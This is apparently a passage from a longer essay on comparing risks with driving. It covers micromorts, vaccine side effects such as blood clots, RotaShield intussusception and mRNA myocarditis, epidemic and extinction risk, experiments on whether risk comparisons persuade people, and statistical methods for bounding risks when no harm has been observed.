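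Here the comparison with driving bears directly on the choice, because getting the vaccine requires the trip. Offit's remark that the drive is the most dangerous part of getting a vaccine is meant to reassure. It might well be true in this case, but it would be a reason to stay at home rather than get the vaccine.

However, this conclusion could easily change. The benefit of several years' protection would outweigh the risk of one drive, and the trip adds almost no risk if the patient is going to the clinic anyway. Another tenth of cases leave the patient with a severe permanent disability, which a count of deaths leaves out. The commenter also thought that sleeping in crowded communal quarters might raise the risk to about one micromort a year, which would easily justify the drive for many students.

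For a more common disease, the risk of the drive hardly matters. At its default settings, an online tool called *Flu vaccine risk-benefit calculator* shows a flu shot preventing 5.4 micromorts in a season and adding 0.04. The drive is more dangerous than the shot, as Offit says, but the shot's benefit is about 50 times the drive's risk.

### Independent and correlated deaths

Micromorts measure the risk to one person, not the chance that many people will die together. Suppose that 20 million people each have a dose that carries one micromort, and that one death does not make another more likely. The expected number of deaths is 20 and the standard deviation is about √20, or 4.5, so the actual number will almost certainly be between 5 and 35. Suppose instead that there is a one-in-a-million chance of a defect that kills all 20 million, and that otherwise nobody dies. Each person still faces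 one micromort and the expected number of deaths is still 20, but the actual number will be either 20 million or, almost certainly, zero.

A patient who cares only about their own survival has no reason to prefer one of these vaccines to the other, but a government has a very good reason to, as does a patient who cares what happens to everyone else.

Clot deaths are mostly like the first case, since one patient's clot does not cause another's. But a mistake in estimating a vaccine's risk affects everyone who has it. When the British estimate rose from 4 to 11 clots per million, it rose for millions of people at once.

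Epidemics are much less like driving. In 2020 the epidemiologist John Ioannidis and colleagues compared the daily risk of dying from Covid with the risk of driving. For people under 65 in 17 of the 24 badly hit places they studied, the Covid risk equaled that of driving 13 to 101 miles a day, or 0.14 to 1.1 micromorts at the 2025 American road death rate per mile. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) replied that car accidents are not contagious. Because infections multiply rather than add up as road deaths do, a small risk to each person can go with an enormous risk to a society. They argued that if a thousand more people than usual have died, the cause is almost certainly the virus rather than car accidents.

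Multiplication also makes the total very sensitive to small errors in the rate of spread. If each infected person infects 1.5 others, one case leads to about 58 new cases in the tenth round of infection. Suppose instead that the number is equally likely to be 1 or 2. The average is still 1.5, but the tenth round will have either 1 case or 1,024, so the expected number is about 512, nearly nine times as many. Uncertainty about the death rate per mile has no such effect on the expected toll of driving, because the toll is roughly proportional to that rate.

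Taleb and his colleagues relied on Cirillo and Taleb's *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), which collected data on 72 epidemics, from 429 BC onward, that had each killed more than 1,000 people. The median toll was 76,000 deaths, but the mean was 4.9 million, because a few epidemics killed so many. Cirillo and Taleb found that the distribution has a fat tail: the chance of exceeding a given toll falls so slowly as the toll rises that extreme events dominate the mean. Without an upper limit on deaths, their fitted distribution has an infinite mean. An epidemic can't kill more people than exist, so they capped the toll at the world's population and got a mean of about 7 million. They concluded that nobody should compare deaths from epidemics with deaths from car accidents or falls from ladders.

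The statistical result is less secure than the original paper suggests. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, showed that a log-normal distribution, which has a finite mean, fits the same 72 epidemics equally well, and that data simulated from it look just like the historical record. But a finite mean hardly makes epidemics easier to compare with driving. With the values Corral fitted, the mean of the underlying log-normal is about 600 times its median, so a typical epidemic would still be a poor guide to the average one, whereas American road deaths never vary that much from one year to the next.

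The objection therefore succeeds against using the driving comparison to set policy, and it holds even if the mean is finite. It is weaker against the calculation by Ioannidis and his colleagues, which estimated an individual's risk during one season. Taleb and his colleagues assert that the figure was wrong even for one person, but they do not show it. Their stronger argument is that Covid deaths in 2020 occurred while governments and individuals were trying to prevent them, so a low death toll during a lockdown is poor evidence that the lockdown was unnecessary.

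### Asteroids and extinction

Averages are a good guide to road safety because road deaths are so numerous. Hansson gives the example of a region where 300 people a year would die in traffic with compulsory seat belts and 400 without, so requiring seat belts would save about 100 lives a year. He contrasts this with a choice between a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that kills 50 people and a 1-in-10 chance of one that kills a single person. The first has the lower expected toll, at 0.05 deaths rather than 0.1, but nobody can promise that choosing it will save lives. Averages become a good guide again if officials make many such choices, because good and bad luck then cancel out, but Hansson says this could never happen with a nuclear war.

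Asteroids are the classic case of averaging over a disaster that hardly ever happens. In 1994 the planetary scientists Clark Chapman and David Morrison estimated that an American's lifetime chance of dying from an asteroid or comet impact was about 1 in 20,000, much the same as the chance of dying in a plane crash. To see how such a number arises, suppose that an impact big enough to kill a quarter of humanity happens once in 500,000 years. Then the average risk is

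0.25 ÷ 500,000 = 0.5 micromorts a year

or about the same as driving 45 miles. This is correct as an average, and it is a fair reason to spend some money looking for asteroids. But plane crashes kill people in most years, while the asteroid deaths in the average would nearly all come from a single day that may be hundreds of thousands of years away.

The asteroid figure also partly reflected how little astronomers knew. Each large asteroid either is or is not on course to hit the Earth in the next century, and when Chapman and Morrison wrote, only a small share of them had been found. Astronomers have since found most of the largest ones near the Earth's orbit, and none is on such a course, so the risk from those asteroids is now much lower, including relative to the risk from driving.

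A comparison of this kind went badly wrong in 2016. A report on global catastrophes by the Global Priorities Project, a British research group, said that, if one estimate was right, human extinction posed over five times the risk to an average person's life that car crashes did. *The Atlantic* put the claim in a headline article. Geier (2016) repeated it for *Fortune* in *Don't Worry About Car Crashes, You're Just Going to Die*, which gave an American's chance of dying in a crash as 1 in 9,395 each year, or 1 in 120 over a lifetime. The chance of extinction was supposed to be 0.1 percent a year.

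The driving figure came from counting deaths, but the extinction figure was an assumption in the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change. Stern's team assumed the 0.1 percent to model how much weight to give future generations, and never offered it as an estimate of the danger. *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (Sandman, 2016) traces how the number's meaning changed. The Global Priorities Project wrote that Stern had "suggested" the number, then called it an estimate in a large pull quote, and *The Atlantic* reported it as a finding. After a critic on Tumblr pointed out the mistake, the group published a correction and the magazine changed its article, but the magazine's note about the change misstated the number as .01, ten times too high.

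The correction removed the evidence for the claim but did not show that the claim was false. For an American to be more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash, the probability of extinction would have to be above 1 in 9,395 a year, or about 1 percent a century. Nobody can check this by counting past cases, because human extinction has never happened. Sandman, a specialist in risk communication, thinks the report's main point survives, since people take precautions against car crashes despite the low odds and could do the same for larger disasters. He is right that this point does not depend on the 0.1 percent figure, but how much precaution is worthwhile does depend on the probability. It also depends on whether extinction is worse than the deaths of everyone alive at the time. Comparing one person's chances of dying leaves out the loss of future generations, which was the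 reason Stern's team had used the number.

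## Whether risk comparisons change what people decide

People who compare a vaccine with driving usually hope to influence a decision. The best-known early advice on how to do this came from experience rather than experiments. Covello, Slovic and Sandman (1988), in *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons*, told managers of chemical plants how to explain the risks of pollution to their neighbors. In the chapter *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons*, they ranked comparisons by how acceptable they expected the public to find them:

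| Rank | Examples of what to compare the risk with |
|---|---|
| 1 | The same risk at another time, an official standard, or another estimate of the same risk |
| 2 | The risk of doing nothing, of another solution, or of the same hazard elsewhere |
| 3 | The peak risk, or the risk of the same harm from all sources |
| 4 | Costs, benefits, or another specific cause of the same disease |
| 5 | An unrelated risk, such as driving |

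The ranking was based on what would annoy an audience rather than what would help it decide. Weighing risk against benefit settled the advice on the AstraZeneca vaccine, but it comes fourth in the ranking because neighbors might see talk of tax revenue or jobs as bribery or blackmail.

The manual's example of the lowest-ranked comparison was a manager telling a public meeting that the plant's emissions are less dangerous than driving to the meeting. The audience would take this to mean that the smaller risk must be more acceptable, and that drivers have lost the right to object. Covello and his co-authors called this "a false argument, based on a flawed premise", which is essentially Premise 3.

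### Tests of the ranking

In *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?*, Roth, Morgan and colleagues (1990) asked four diverse groups to judge 14 example statements from a risk communication manual. They found no correlation between the groups' judgments and the manual's ranking of the statements. Slovic, Kraus and Covello (1990) replied in *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?* They were particularly surprised that the comparison of unrelated risks did fairly well. They thought the calm setting might have helped, since the subjects imagined advising a manager who faced no hostility. They also agreed with Roth's group that this comparison was unusually modest, because it was presented only as a way to put the risk in context and did not claim that the risk was acceptable.

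Branden Johnson tested both explanations on residents of New Jersey. In *Are Some Risk Comparisons More Effective Under Conflict?* (2003), Johnson gave the statements to over 200 people and added a scenario in which the town was in conflict with a manager it didn't know. The ranking failed again in both scenarios, and individuals disagreed so much that no single ranking would have fitted them. In *Risk Comparisons, Conflict, and Risk Acceptability Claims* (2004), Johnson had 303 people rate ten comparisons. After each comparison, some of them also read, "So our factory's risks should be acceptable to you." This sentence bluntly states the conclusion of the argument from driving, yet it did not lower the ratings. People who had not read it were just as likely to think that the manager was trying to persuade them.

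But people can approve of a comparison without being persuaded by it. In the 2004 study, the comparisons did not significantly reduce estimates of the factory's risk. People who read about a conflict and also saw the blunt sentence found the risk less acceptable than people who read about a calm town. In 2001, Sandman conceded that later research had not supported all of the manual's "seat-of-the-pants conclusions", but he stood by its warning about the worst comparisons, especially for outraged audiences. The questionnaire results provide little support for that warning, though answering questions about an imaginary town is a weak test of how angry neighbors would react.

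### A mock trial over asbestos

Slovic, Kraus and Covello had also tested whether comparisons change judgments. They asked 117 people to act as jurors in a case against a company that had supplied asbestos insulation to a school. All of them learned that three years at the school added 0.23 micromorts, about the risk of driving 21 miles. A second group also heard a defense expert compare this with 11 micromorts from a lifetime of eating peanut butter, which can contain a natural toxin, and 170 micromorts from drinking a daily diet soda containing saccharin. A third group heard the defense expert and then a critic.

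| Information | Jurors | Mean perceived risk, from 1 to 7 | Found the company guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The asbestos risk alone | 30 | 3.53 | 54% |
| With the comparisons | 27 | 2.48 | 30% |
| With the comparisons and the critic | 60 | 3.53 | 52% |

The critic argued that accepting one risk does not commit anybody to accepting a lower one, which contradicts Premise 3. He added that the children had no choice, that the asbestos brought no offsetting benefit, and that levels could rise far above the average during repairs. Because he made all these points together, the experiment can't show which of them persuaded the jurors. He also conceded that the risk might be very low, yet the jurors who heard him rated it as high as those who had seen no comparisons did. They may have doubted the figure, or used the scale to rate how objectionable the risk was rather than how large.

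Johnson (2002) repeated the experiment in *Stability and Inoculation of Risk Comparisons' Effects Under Conflict*. The comparisons and the criticism again had opposite effects, but much weaker ones. Each changed only a minority of judgments, and people's general beliefs about risk, such as how likely cancer is after contact with a carcinogen, mattered more. In one version, the defense expert dismissed the likely criticisms in advance, and the critic had less influence.

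### Blood clots and car deaths

*Effects of side-effect risk framing strategies on COVID-19 vaccine intentions* (Sudharsanan, Favaretti and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomized trial that is the largest direct test of a comparison with driving. In the summer of 2021, the researchers recruited 4,502 adults in the United States and 4,496 in the United Kingdom through a website that pays research participants. Everyone read about a hypothetical Covid vaccine that might cause serious blood clots in 1 of every 100,000 people, then said whether they would take it. The researchers asked those already vaccinated to answer as if they were not.

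*The effect of framing and communicating COVID-19 vaccine side-effect risks* (Sudharsanan, Favaretti and colleagues, 2021) is a trial protocol that gives the wording participants saw. The researchers assigned a third of the participants to see the side-effect risk without a comparison, a third to see it compared with motor-vehicle deaths and a third to see it compared with Covid deaths. Half of those who saw a comparison were given a death rate. Americans in this group read that 12 in 100,000 people had died in motor-vehicle accidents in the past year, or that 170 in 100,000 unvaccinated people had died of Covid. The British figures were 2.6 and 108. The other half were given a ratio, such as "1/12th of the risk". Separately, a random half of all participants saw the words "very low risk" after the number.

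Among people who did not see the wording being tested, about 65 percent said they would take the vaccine. The changes were:

| Wording | Change in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| "Very low risk" | +3.0 | 1.0 to 4.9 |
| Comparison with motor-vehicle deaths | +2.4 | 0.001 to 4.7 |
| Comparison with Covid deaths | +0.8 | −1.6 to 3.2 |
| A ratio instead of two separate rates | +1.3 | −1.1 to 3.6 |

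People who saw both the label and the driving comparison were 6.1 points more willing than people who saw neither, with an interval from 2.8 to 9.5. This is close to the sum of the separate effects, 5.4 points. The researchers had not planned this analysis.

The lower end of the interval for the driving comparison is barely above zero, so the true effect may be negligible. If the effect is 2.4 points, the comparison persuaded about one in fifteen of the people who would not otherwise have said yes. The trial does not establish that the driving comparison worked better than the Covid one. The two effects differ by 1.6 points, and with about 3,000 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about 2.4 points. Sudharsanan and colleagues were surprised that driving had the larger effect, and suggested that people find it a more familiar comparison.

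The comparison was also rough, because it set the risk of a clot from a vaccine against the risk of dying in a year of traffic. The British ratio was wrong. Participants were to read that the clot risk was "almost 1/4th" of the risk of dying in a motor-vehicle accident, but the two risks were in a ratio of 1 to 2.6, so the clot risk was nearly two-fifths as large.

An effect of two or three points would be worth having if it carried over to real vaccinations, since changing a line of text costs almost nothing. But the trial measured what people said about an imaginary vaccine moments after reading the text. Over two-thirds of the Americans were aged 18 to 30, and the researchers could not tell whether the people who changed their answers were already vaccinated.

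### Showing the benefit as well

In *Infographics on risks associated with COVID-19*, Felgendreff, Siegers and colleagues (2024) tested the Winton Centre's comparison of the AstraZeneca vaccine's harms and benefits in Germany, where confidence in the vaccine was low. In April 2021 they randomly assigned 824 people to see either no graphic or one that showed, by age, clots and the intensive-care admissions the vaccine would prevent, at a low or a high infection rate. In a second experiment a month later, they analyzed answers from 986 unvaccinated people, some of whom saw the numbers as a table, circles or small human figures.

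In the first experiment, the graphic lowered the perceived risk of having the vaccine from 4.18 to 3.63 on a seven-point scale, about 0.3 standard deviations. The drop was similar in the second. But intention to have the vaccine did not rise in either experiment; in the first, it was 3.82 without the graphic and 3.73 with it. The style of the graphic did not affect how likely people thought clots were.

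The German results are consistent with the British and American trial, whose increase of 2.4 points from 65 percent is only about 0.05 standard deviations, too small for the German experiments to detect. A good graphic would not necessarily have raised intention anyway, since the figures for the low infection rate gave people in their twenties a reason to wait for another vaccine. More strikingly, figures for a tenfold higher infection rate, at which the benefit outweighed the risk of clots at every age, did not raise intention either. Perhaps people ignored this rate because they knew it was not their own. Confidence in the vaccine and a preference for other brands were much better predictors of intention.

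Figures may also have so little influence because parents respond more to how severe a harm is than to how likely it is. In a choice experiment reported in *The Effect of Perceived Risks on the Demand for Vaccination*, Sadique, Devlin and colleagues (2013) asked 369 British mothers whether they would give a child various hypothetical vaccines. Their choices depended on the severity of the disease and the side effects, but the probabilities had no significant effect. If parents generally decide this way, telling them that a fatal clot is rarer than a fatal crash informs them about probability, which matters less to them than severity.

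Some people start with estimates that are far from the actual risk. Byerley, Horne and colleagues (2024), in *An effective COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy intervention focused on the relative risks*, surveyed 400 Americans in May 2022. The respondents' median estimate of the chance of a serious reaction to a Covid vaccine was 20 percent. The rate of severe allergic reactions to the Pfizer vaccine is about 2 in a million. Many respondents answered 50 percent, which may just mean "I don't know".

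Byerley and colleagues randomly assigned these people to see either material from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or an online tool that uses bar graphs to compare the risks of vaccination and infection. After using the tool, 62.0 percent thought infection was riskier than vaccination, up from 48.8 percent. The CDC material did not significantly change that belief. Yet the share who would "definitely not" get vaccinated fell by about the same amount in both groups, from 25.3 to 16.3 percent with the tool and 16.1 percent with the CDC material. In November the researchers showed the tool to another 615 people, and that share fell from 25.2 to 15.4 percent.

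The tool therefore did better at changing beliefs about relative risk, but not at reducing outright refusal. Every group saw some information, so it is also unclear how much of the drop came from asking the same question twice. The November survey had no comparison group at all.

### Trials that counted appointments and vaccinations

Researchers have measured actual behavior more often for reminders and payments than for comparisons. Sudharsanan and colleagues describe an American trial in which text-message reminders raised Covid vaccination by 3.57 percentage points, and a Swedish one in which a payment of about $24 raised it by 4.2 points and health information had no detectable effect. In the closest test of risk framing, at a large Pennsylvania health system, emails that presented the risks of Covid differently raised vaccination appointments by around 3.5 points, as did emails about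 what other people were doing. None of these trials tested a comparison with driving, so its effect on actual vaccination is unknown.

Newer evidence on the effects of information in general is mixed. The 2026 review *Interventions Addressing Vaccine Hesitancy in the WHO European Region* includes some information campaigns that raised intention to vaccinate and others that did not.

### Informing and manipulating

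A comparison can be accurate and still manipulative, because the speaker can choose it for its effect. If a quarter of the clots from the hypothetical vaccine are fatal, a dose carries 2.5 micromorts. A health official could truthfully say that this equals about eight days of average American road risk, and an opponent of the vaccine could truthfully say that it is over twenty times the risk of driving ten miles to the clinic and back.

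Giving the number alone also influences how people judge a risk. Jurors who saw no comparisons rated 0.23 micromorts near the middle of the scale, although they probably took larger risks every week without thinking about them. Someone who does not know whether 1 in 100,000 is large or small needs something to compare it with.

Sandman (1993), in *Is This a Good Risk Comparison?*, suggests that speakers ask themselves whether they want to make the size of a risk clear or make their opponents look bad, and whether they are trying to decide for the audience what is acceptable. The 1988 manual also told managers to admit the company's stake and explain why they were offering a comparison. A reasonable test, then, is whether the comparison would still work if the audience knew why the speaker had chosen it. A doctor who says "I use driving because most people have a feel for it, and it only tells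 you about size" would pass this test, but a doctor who uses the comparison to avoid a question about alternatives would fail it.

Whether a comparison persuades people is a poor measure of whether it informs them. Sudharsanan and colleagues say that framing changes the mental shortcuts people use without taking away their agency, but they measured only willingness to be vaccinated and perceived safety, not understanding. Better information about the AstraZeneca vaccine might reasonably have made a 25-year-old less willing to take it if they could soon get a different one. *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects* notes that some countries treat vaccination as an individual medical decision that requires informed consent. In those countries, patients are entitled to the relevant facts even if the facts deter some of them.

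### When the stated risk goes up

Reassurance may also reduce trust later. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (2022), Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues asked 328 British adults in November 2020 to imagine a government announcement about a Covid vaccine. Half read that the vaccine was 60 percent effective and would drive down infections. The others read that it was between 50 and 70 percent effective, that the data did not allow a more precise figure, and that the vaccine would "hopefully" drive down infections. Everyone then learned that, according to the best research, the figure was closer to 40 percent.

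People who read the confident version and people who read the version admitting uncertainty trusted the official equally at first. After the bad news, trust and intention to vaccinate fell in both groups, but each fell about a third of a standard deviation further among those who had read the confident version.

That revision concerned how well the vaccine worked, not how dangerous it was. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025), a review of this research, reports that admitting uncertainty about side effects can also protect trust when the evidence changes. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about Covid vaccines. Almost 35 percent said that what scientists and politicians had told them about Covid made them more skeptical of vaccines in general,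 and about 61 percent of that group felt that key information was missing. The survey is weaker evidence than the experiment because hesitant people may blame officials for doubts they already had.

A comparison with a year of driving would still have been true after Britain raised its estimate from 4 to 11 clots per million, because a dose was still much less dangerous than a year on the roads. But the comparison would have been too crude to show that the estimated risk had nearly tripled, and a change of that size could alter the decision for younger people. A speaker who had compared the dose with three days of the 30-mile commute would have had to change the figure to eight days, and could have prepared people for this by giving a range from the start.

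People told that a risk is "very low" may find it harder to revise their view than people given a number. Gretton and Mastroianni cite studies in which people accepted bad news more easily after a numerical estimate than after a verbal one such as "unlikely". In the British and American trial, the label "very low risk" raised willingness at least as much as a comparison with driving did, but the researchers questioned people only once, before anything could go wrong.

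## What can be concluded when no harm has been seen

Anyone who gives the public a range for a new vaccine's risk has to set an upper limit. Early on, the main evidence may be a trial in which the vaccine killed nobody, so Premise 1 of the argument from driving compares a counted road toll with a count of zero. The true risk could still be well above zero, and how high it could be depends largely on how many people the researchers followed. A short trial can put an upper limit only on the risk of harms that appear within days or weeks, and other evidence is needed for harms that take years to appear.

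### The rule of three

If a vaccine kills each recipient with probability *p*, the chance that none of *n* recipients dies is (1 − *p*)^*n*, as with the doctor who never sees a seizure. The larger *p* is, the luckier such a result would be. To find the largest risk that still fits the result tolerably well, statisticians usually set this probability at 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

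*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, credit it to the Canadian statistician James Hanley and recommend it for groups of more than 30. For 30 patients it gives an upper limit of 10 percent, close to the exact figure of 9.5. Eypasch and his colleagues, themselves surgeons, wanted other surgeons to stop treating a complication rate of zero as proof of safety. A surgeon who has done 50 operations without a disaster may still have a disaster rate as high as 6 percent.

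The result is an upper bound, not a best estimate. If the risk were 3/*n*, there would be a one-in-twenty chance that all *n* people survived, and any smaller risk, including zero, would make that outcome more likely. The bound can therefore be far above the true risk. If a vaccine carries one micromort and 20,000 people have it, there is a 98 percent chance that nobody dies, in which case the rule gives a bound of 150 micromorts. One applied statistician complained to Decision Science News that the rule sometimes produces "a very broad confidence interval".

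Turned around, the rule shows how many people must have a vaccine, with no deaths from it, before the bound falls below a given amount of driving:

| Driving | Micromorts | People needed, with no deaths |
|---|---|---|
| A year of the 30-mile commute | 76 | 39,500 |
| One day of the commute | 0.33 | 9.1 million |
| A 10-mile round trip to a doctor | 0.11 | 27 million |

No trial is large enough for the second or third row of the table. Offit's remark about the drive to the doctor needs evidence from tens of millions of recipients, or some other reason for confidence.

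Drivers can conclude even less from their own records. Forty years of commuting is 9,200 working days, so a driver who has survived them all can conclude only that the risk is below 326 micromorts a day, about a thousand times the actual rate. Even that is too strong a conclusion, because every living driver has survived every trip so far, and people know how dangerous driving is from other people's deaths.

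Over 20,000 people received the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine in its main trial. If it killed none of them, the rule gives an upper bound of 150 micromorts on the risk of death, about the same as two years of commuting. In *Are the vaccines safe?*, Freiberger and Thomas (2020) acknowledged that the trials could have missed a harm that affects 1 person in 100,000. A trial of this size would have an 82 percent chance of including no cases of such a harm. But they argued that this hardly mattered, because Covid had killed about 11 in every 10,000 people in Britain that year. That is about 1,100 micromorts, seven times the bound.

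The absence of deaths in the trial was therefore enough by itself to reassure the average person, but not young adults. Covid killed about 40 in a million infected people under 35, well below 150 in a million. Anyone who recommended the vaccine to a 25-year-old to reduce the risk of death was relying on something besides the absence of deaths in the trial.

### From an upper bound to a best estimate

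Bayesian statistics can provide a best estimate, but only by starting from a prior, which is a set of beliefs about the risk before the trial. A convenient kind of prior has two numbers, *a* and *b*, which work as if one had already seen *a* deaths and *b* survivors. They need not be whole numbers. After *n* more survivors, the best estimate is

*a* ÷ (*a* + *b* + *n*)

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every value of the risk, from 0 to 1, as equally likely at the start. This makes *a* and *b* both 1 and gives an estimate of 1/(*n* + 2), a case of his rule of succession. In the 1940s, the British geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior that sets both numbers to one half, which gives an estimate of 0.5/(*n* + 1). He wanted the prior to lead to the same conclusions whether people expressed the risk as a probability, as odds or in some other way.

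Neither prior contains any information about vaccines. For a third, suppose that someone reviews earlier vaccines and concludes that their fatal risk averages one micromort, with most much safer than that and a few much more dangerous. Setting *a* to 0.1 and *b* to 100,000 gives this average and leaves a 2.4 percent chance that a new vaccine carries more than ten micromorts. The figures are made up, but the form is realistic. After a trial in which 20,000 people have the vaccine and none die of it, the three priors lead to these conclusions:

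| Prior | Best estimate, in micromorts | 95% upper limit, in micromorts | Chance that the risk is below a year of commuting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 50 | 150 | 78% |
| Jeffreys | 25 | 96 | 92% |
| Earlier vaccines | 0.8 | 4.8 | Over 99.99% |

The highest estimate is 60 times the lowest, although all the estimates use the same trial. In the last row, the trial lowers the estimate only from 1 micromort to 0.8, so nearly all the reassurance comes from what people already knew about other vaccines.

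Laplace's upper limit is the same as the one from the rule of three. Someone who reads that rule as a 95 percent chance that the risk is below 3/*n* is in effect using Laplace's prior. But under that prior, before the trial, the vaccine is as likely to kill more than half of its recipients as to kill fewer, and no doctor who believed that would inject even one volunteer.

Using such a prior to be on the safe side can lead to worse decisions, according to *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper that recommends being "candid" rather than "conservative". For example, a young adult who is sure to catch Covid might have a 40-micromort risk of dying from it. A vaccine that prevents 80 percent of deaths would save this person 32 micromorts. Refusing the vaccine looks right if its own risk is 50 micromorts, as Laplace's prior implies, but accepting it looks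 right if the risk is 25, as Jeffreys's implies. The decision would then depend on which prior was used, even though nobody actually believes either.

Whoever chooses an informative prior can choose one that gives the answer they want. A manufacturer might review only the safest earlier vaccines, and an opponent only the least safe. Uninformative priors don't remove this problem, as the table shows, but they make it harder to tailor the result to a particular product. A fair compromise is to publish the prior, the reasons for it, and the answers that other reasonable priors would give.

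### Ranges of probability and reference classes

Some statisticians and philosophers think we should then report the whole range of answers. In this approach, called imprecise probability, a person's degree of belief can be a set of probabilities instead of one number. The statistician Peter Walley worked out the mathematics in detail in 1991. The three priors above give a range of 0.8 to 50 micromorts. Imprecise probability falls between the views of Knight, who thought some chances have no number, and Kaplan and Garrick, who thought everyone with the same evidence should arrive at the same number.

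A range can still settle some comparisons. All three estimates are lower than the risk from a year of commuting and higher than the risk from a day of it, so on the best estimates, Premise 1 is true for the year and false for the day, whichever prior one uses. If 20 million people had the vaccine and none died of it, the range would shrink to between 0.005 and 0.05 micromorts, and the dose would count as safer than a day's commute too. When the figure for driving lies inside the range, anyone who asserts Premise 1 has to defend a particular prior first.

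The method's weakness is that someone still has to decide which priors to allow. If they allow every possible prior, including those that no trial could shift, the range never narrows. Excluding unreasonable priors requires an argument about which past cases the new vaccine resembles.

Those past cases are the reference class. In the nineteenth century, the logician John Venn noticed that everything belongs to many classes at once, and that the frequencies in them differ. In 2020 the first Covid vaccines made with messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions for cells to make a viral protein, belonged to the classes of vaccines, injected medicines, and products using a technology that no regulator had fully licensed before. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of probability, advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. But only small trials had tested earlier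 mRNA vaccines, so the narrowest class contained few people. The broad class of all vaccines included live ones, which, unlike mRNA, can harm people by infecting them.

Kaplan and Garrick's list has a separate line for each outcome, and different lines can have different reference classes, depending on how each harm would come about. A severe allergic reaction can follow almost any injection, so the record of all injected products is evidence about that risk. Other vaccines are a better guide to harms from an overactive immune response. If a product could cause harm in a way that no earlier product could, no reference class covers that harm, and the estimate should be correspondingly vague.

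The class should also include the failures. Someone who estimates the danger of a new vaccine from the vaccines that children receive today leaves out those, such as RotaShield, that regulators or manufacturers withdrew because they proved harmful.

### RotaShield and harms that also happen by chance

RotaShield, licensed in the United States in 1998, was the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea in infants. It could also cause intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. Some infants get intussusception without any vaccine, so the count in a large trial will rarely be zero, and the rule of three doesn't help. Researchers need a comparison group to tell whether the count is higher than it would be without the vaccine.

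Before RotaShield was licensed, 10,054 infants received it in trials and 5 of them developed intussusception, compared with 1 of the 4,633 infants who did not receive it. If the vaccine were harmless, at least five of the six cases would still have fallen in the larger group about 39 percent of the time, so the result was easy to attribute to chance. But a rare harm may produce only a small difference between the groups, as RotaShield's did. For this reason, a similar argument by Freiberger and Thomas about the Pfizer vaccine fails. They wrote that none of the serious problems seen in its trial were due to the vaccine, because such problems were about equally common in both groups.

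Detecting an increase takes far more people than ruling out a risk when the count is zero. If the chance of the harm is *p*₁ without the vaccine and *p*₂ with it, an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent level requires roughly

7.85 × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

people in each group. Suppose that 1 infant in 10,000 would have an obstruction during the trial anyway and the vaccine doubles this. Each group then needs about 235,000 infants. If the harm never occurred naturally, 30,000 vaccinated infants with no cases would be enough to put the bound at 1 in 10,000.

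The first warning came from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which accepts reports of illness after vaccination from American doctors, patients and families. In July 1999 the CDC published 15 reports of intussusception after RotaShield, as the physician Jake Scott recounts in *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, an opinion article for CIDRAP, an infectious-disease center at the University of Minnesota. The CDC recommended postponing further doses while it investigated.

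Fifteen was not obviously too many. Parents had by then brought infants for about 1.5 million doses, and before the vaccine existed, about 51 in every 100,000 American infants went to hospital with intussusception each year. The number to expect in the week after a dose, from chance alone, was

1,500,000 × 0.00051 ÷ 52 ≈ 15

But doctors report only some of the illnesses they see, so 15 reports suggested more than 15 cases. Most of the reported infants had also fallen ill within a week of a dose, whereas coincidental cases should be spread evenly over time.

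Studies with comparison groups then confirmed that RotaShield raised the risk of intussusception. Trudy Murphy and colleagues reported in 2001 that the odds of intussusception were about 22 times normal 3 to 14 days after the first dose. They estimated one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 vaccinated infants. The manufacturer had already withdrawn the vaccine in October 1999.

The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines had to show that theirs were different, so each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants. In the RotaTeq trial, 6 vaccinated infants and 5 in the placebo group had intussusception within six weeks of a dose. None of the roughly 34,000 vaccinated infants had it in the six weeks after the first dose, the most dangerous time with RotaShield. The rule of three does apply to that period, and it gives an upper bound of about 1 in 11,000, just below the range Murphy's group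 estimated for RotaShield.

So the trial was about as large as needed to rule out a risk as large as RotaShield's, and it could not rule out a much smaller one. After millions more doses, researchers found a smaller risk with the newer vaccines. The CDC estimates it at between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 100,000.

### Myocarditis after mRNA vaccines

The trials of the mRNA vaccines missed myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Cases linked to the vaccines mostly occur in young men, usually within a week of the second dose, and a trial of 20,000 vaccinated people includes at most a few thousand young men. Matthew Oster and colleagues later counted about 106 cases per million second doses of the Pfizer vaccine among American males aged 16 and 17. A trial that vaccinated 2,000 people at that level of risk would have an 81 percent chance of producing no cases.

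Israeli doctors noticed heart inflammation after vaccination in the spring of 2021, and American reports soon confirmed the problem. Figures presented to the CDC's vaccine advisers that June covered 4.3 million second doses given to men aged 18 to 24. At normal rates, between 1 and 8 cases would be expected in the following week, and VAERS had 219. With RotaShield, the reports only matched the number expected by chance, and it took further studies to show that the vaccine was responsible. Here the excess was too large for coincidence to be a serious explanation, even without allowing for unreported cases.

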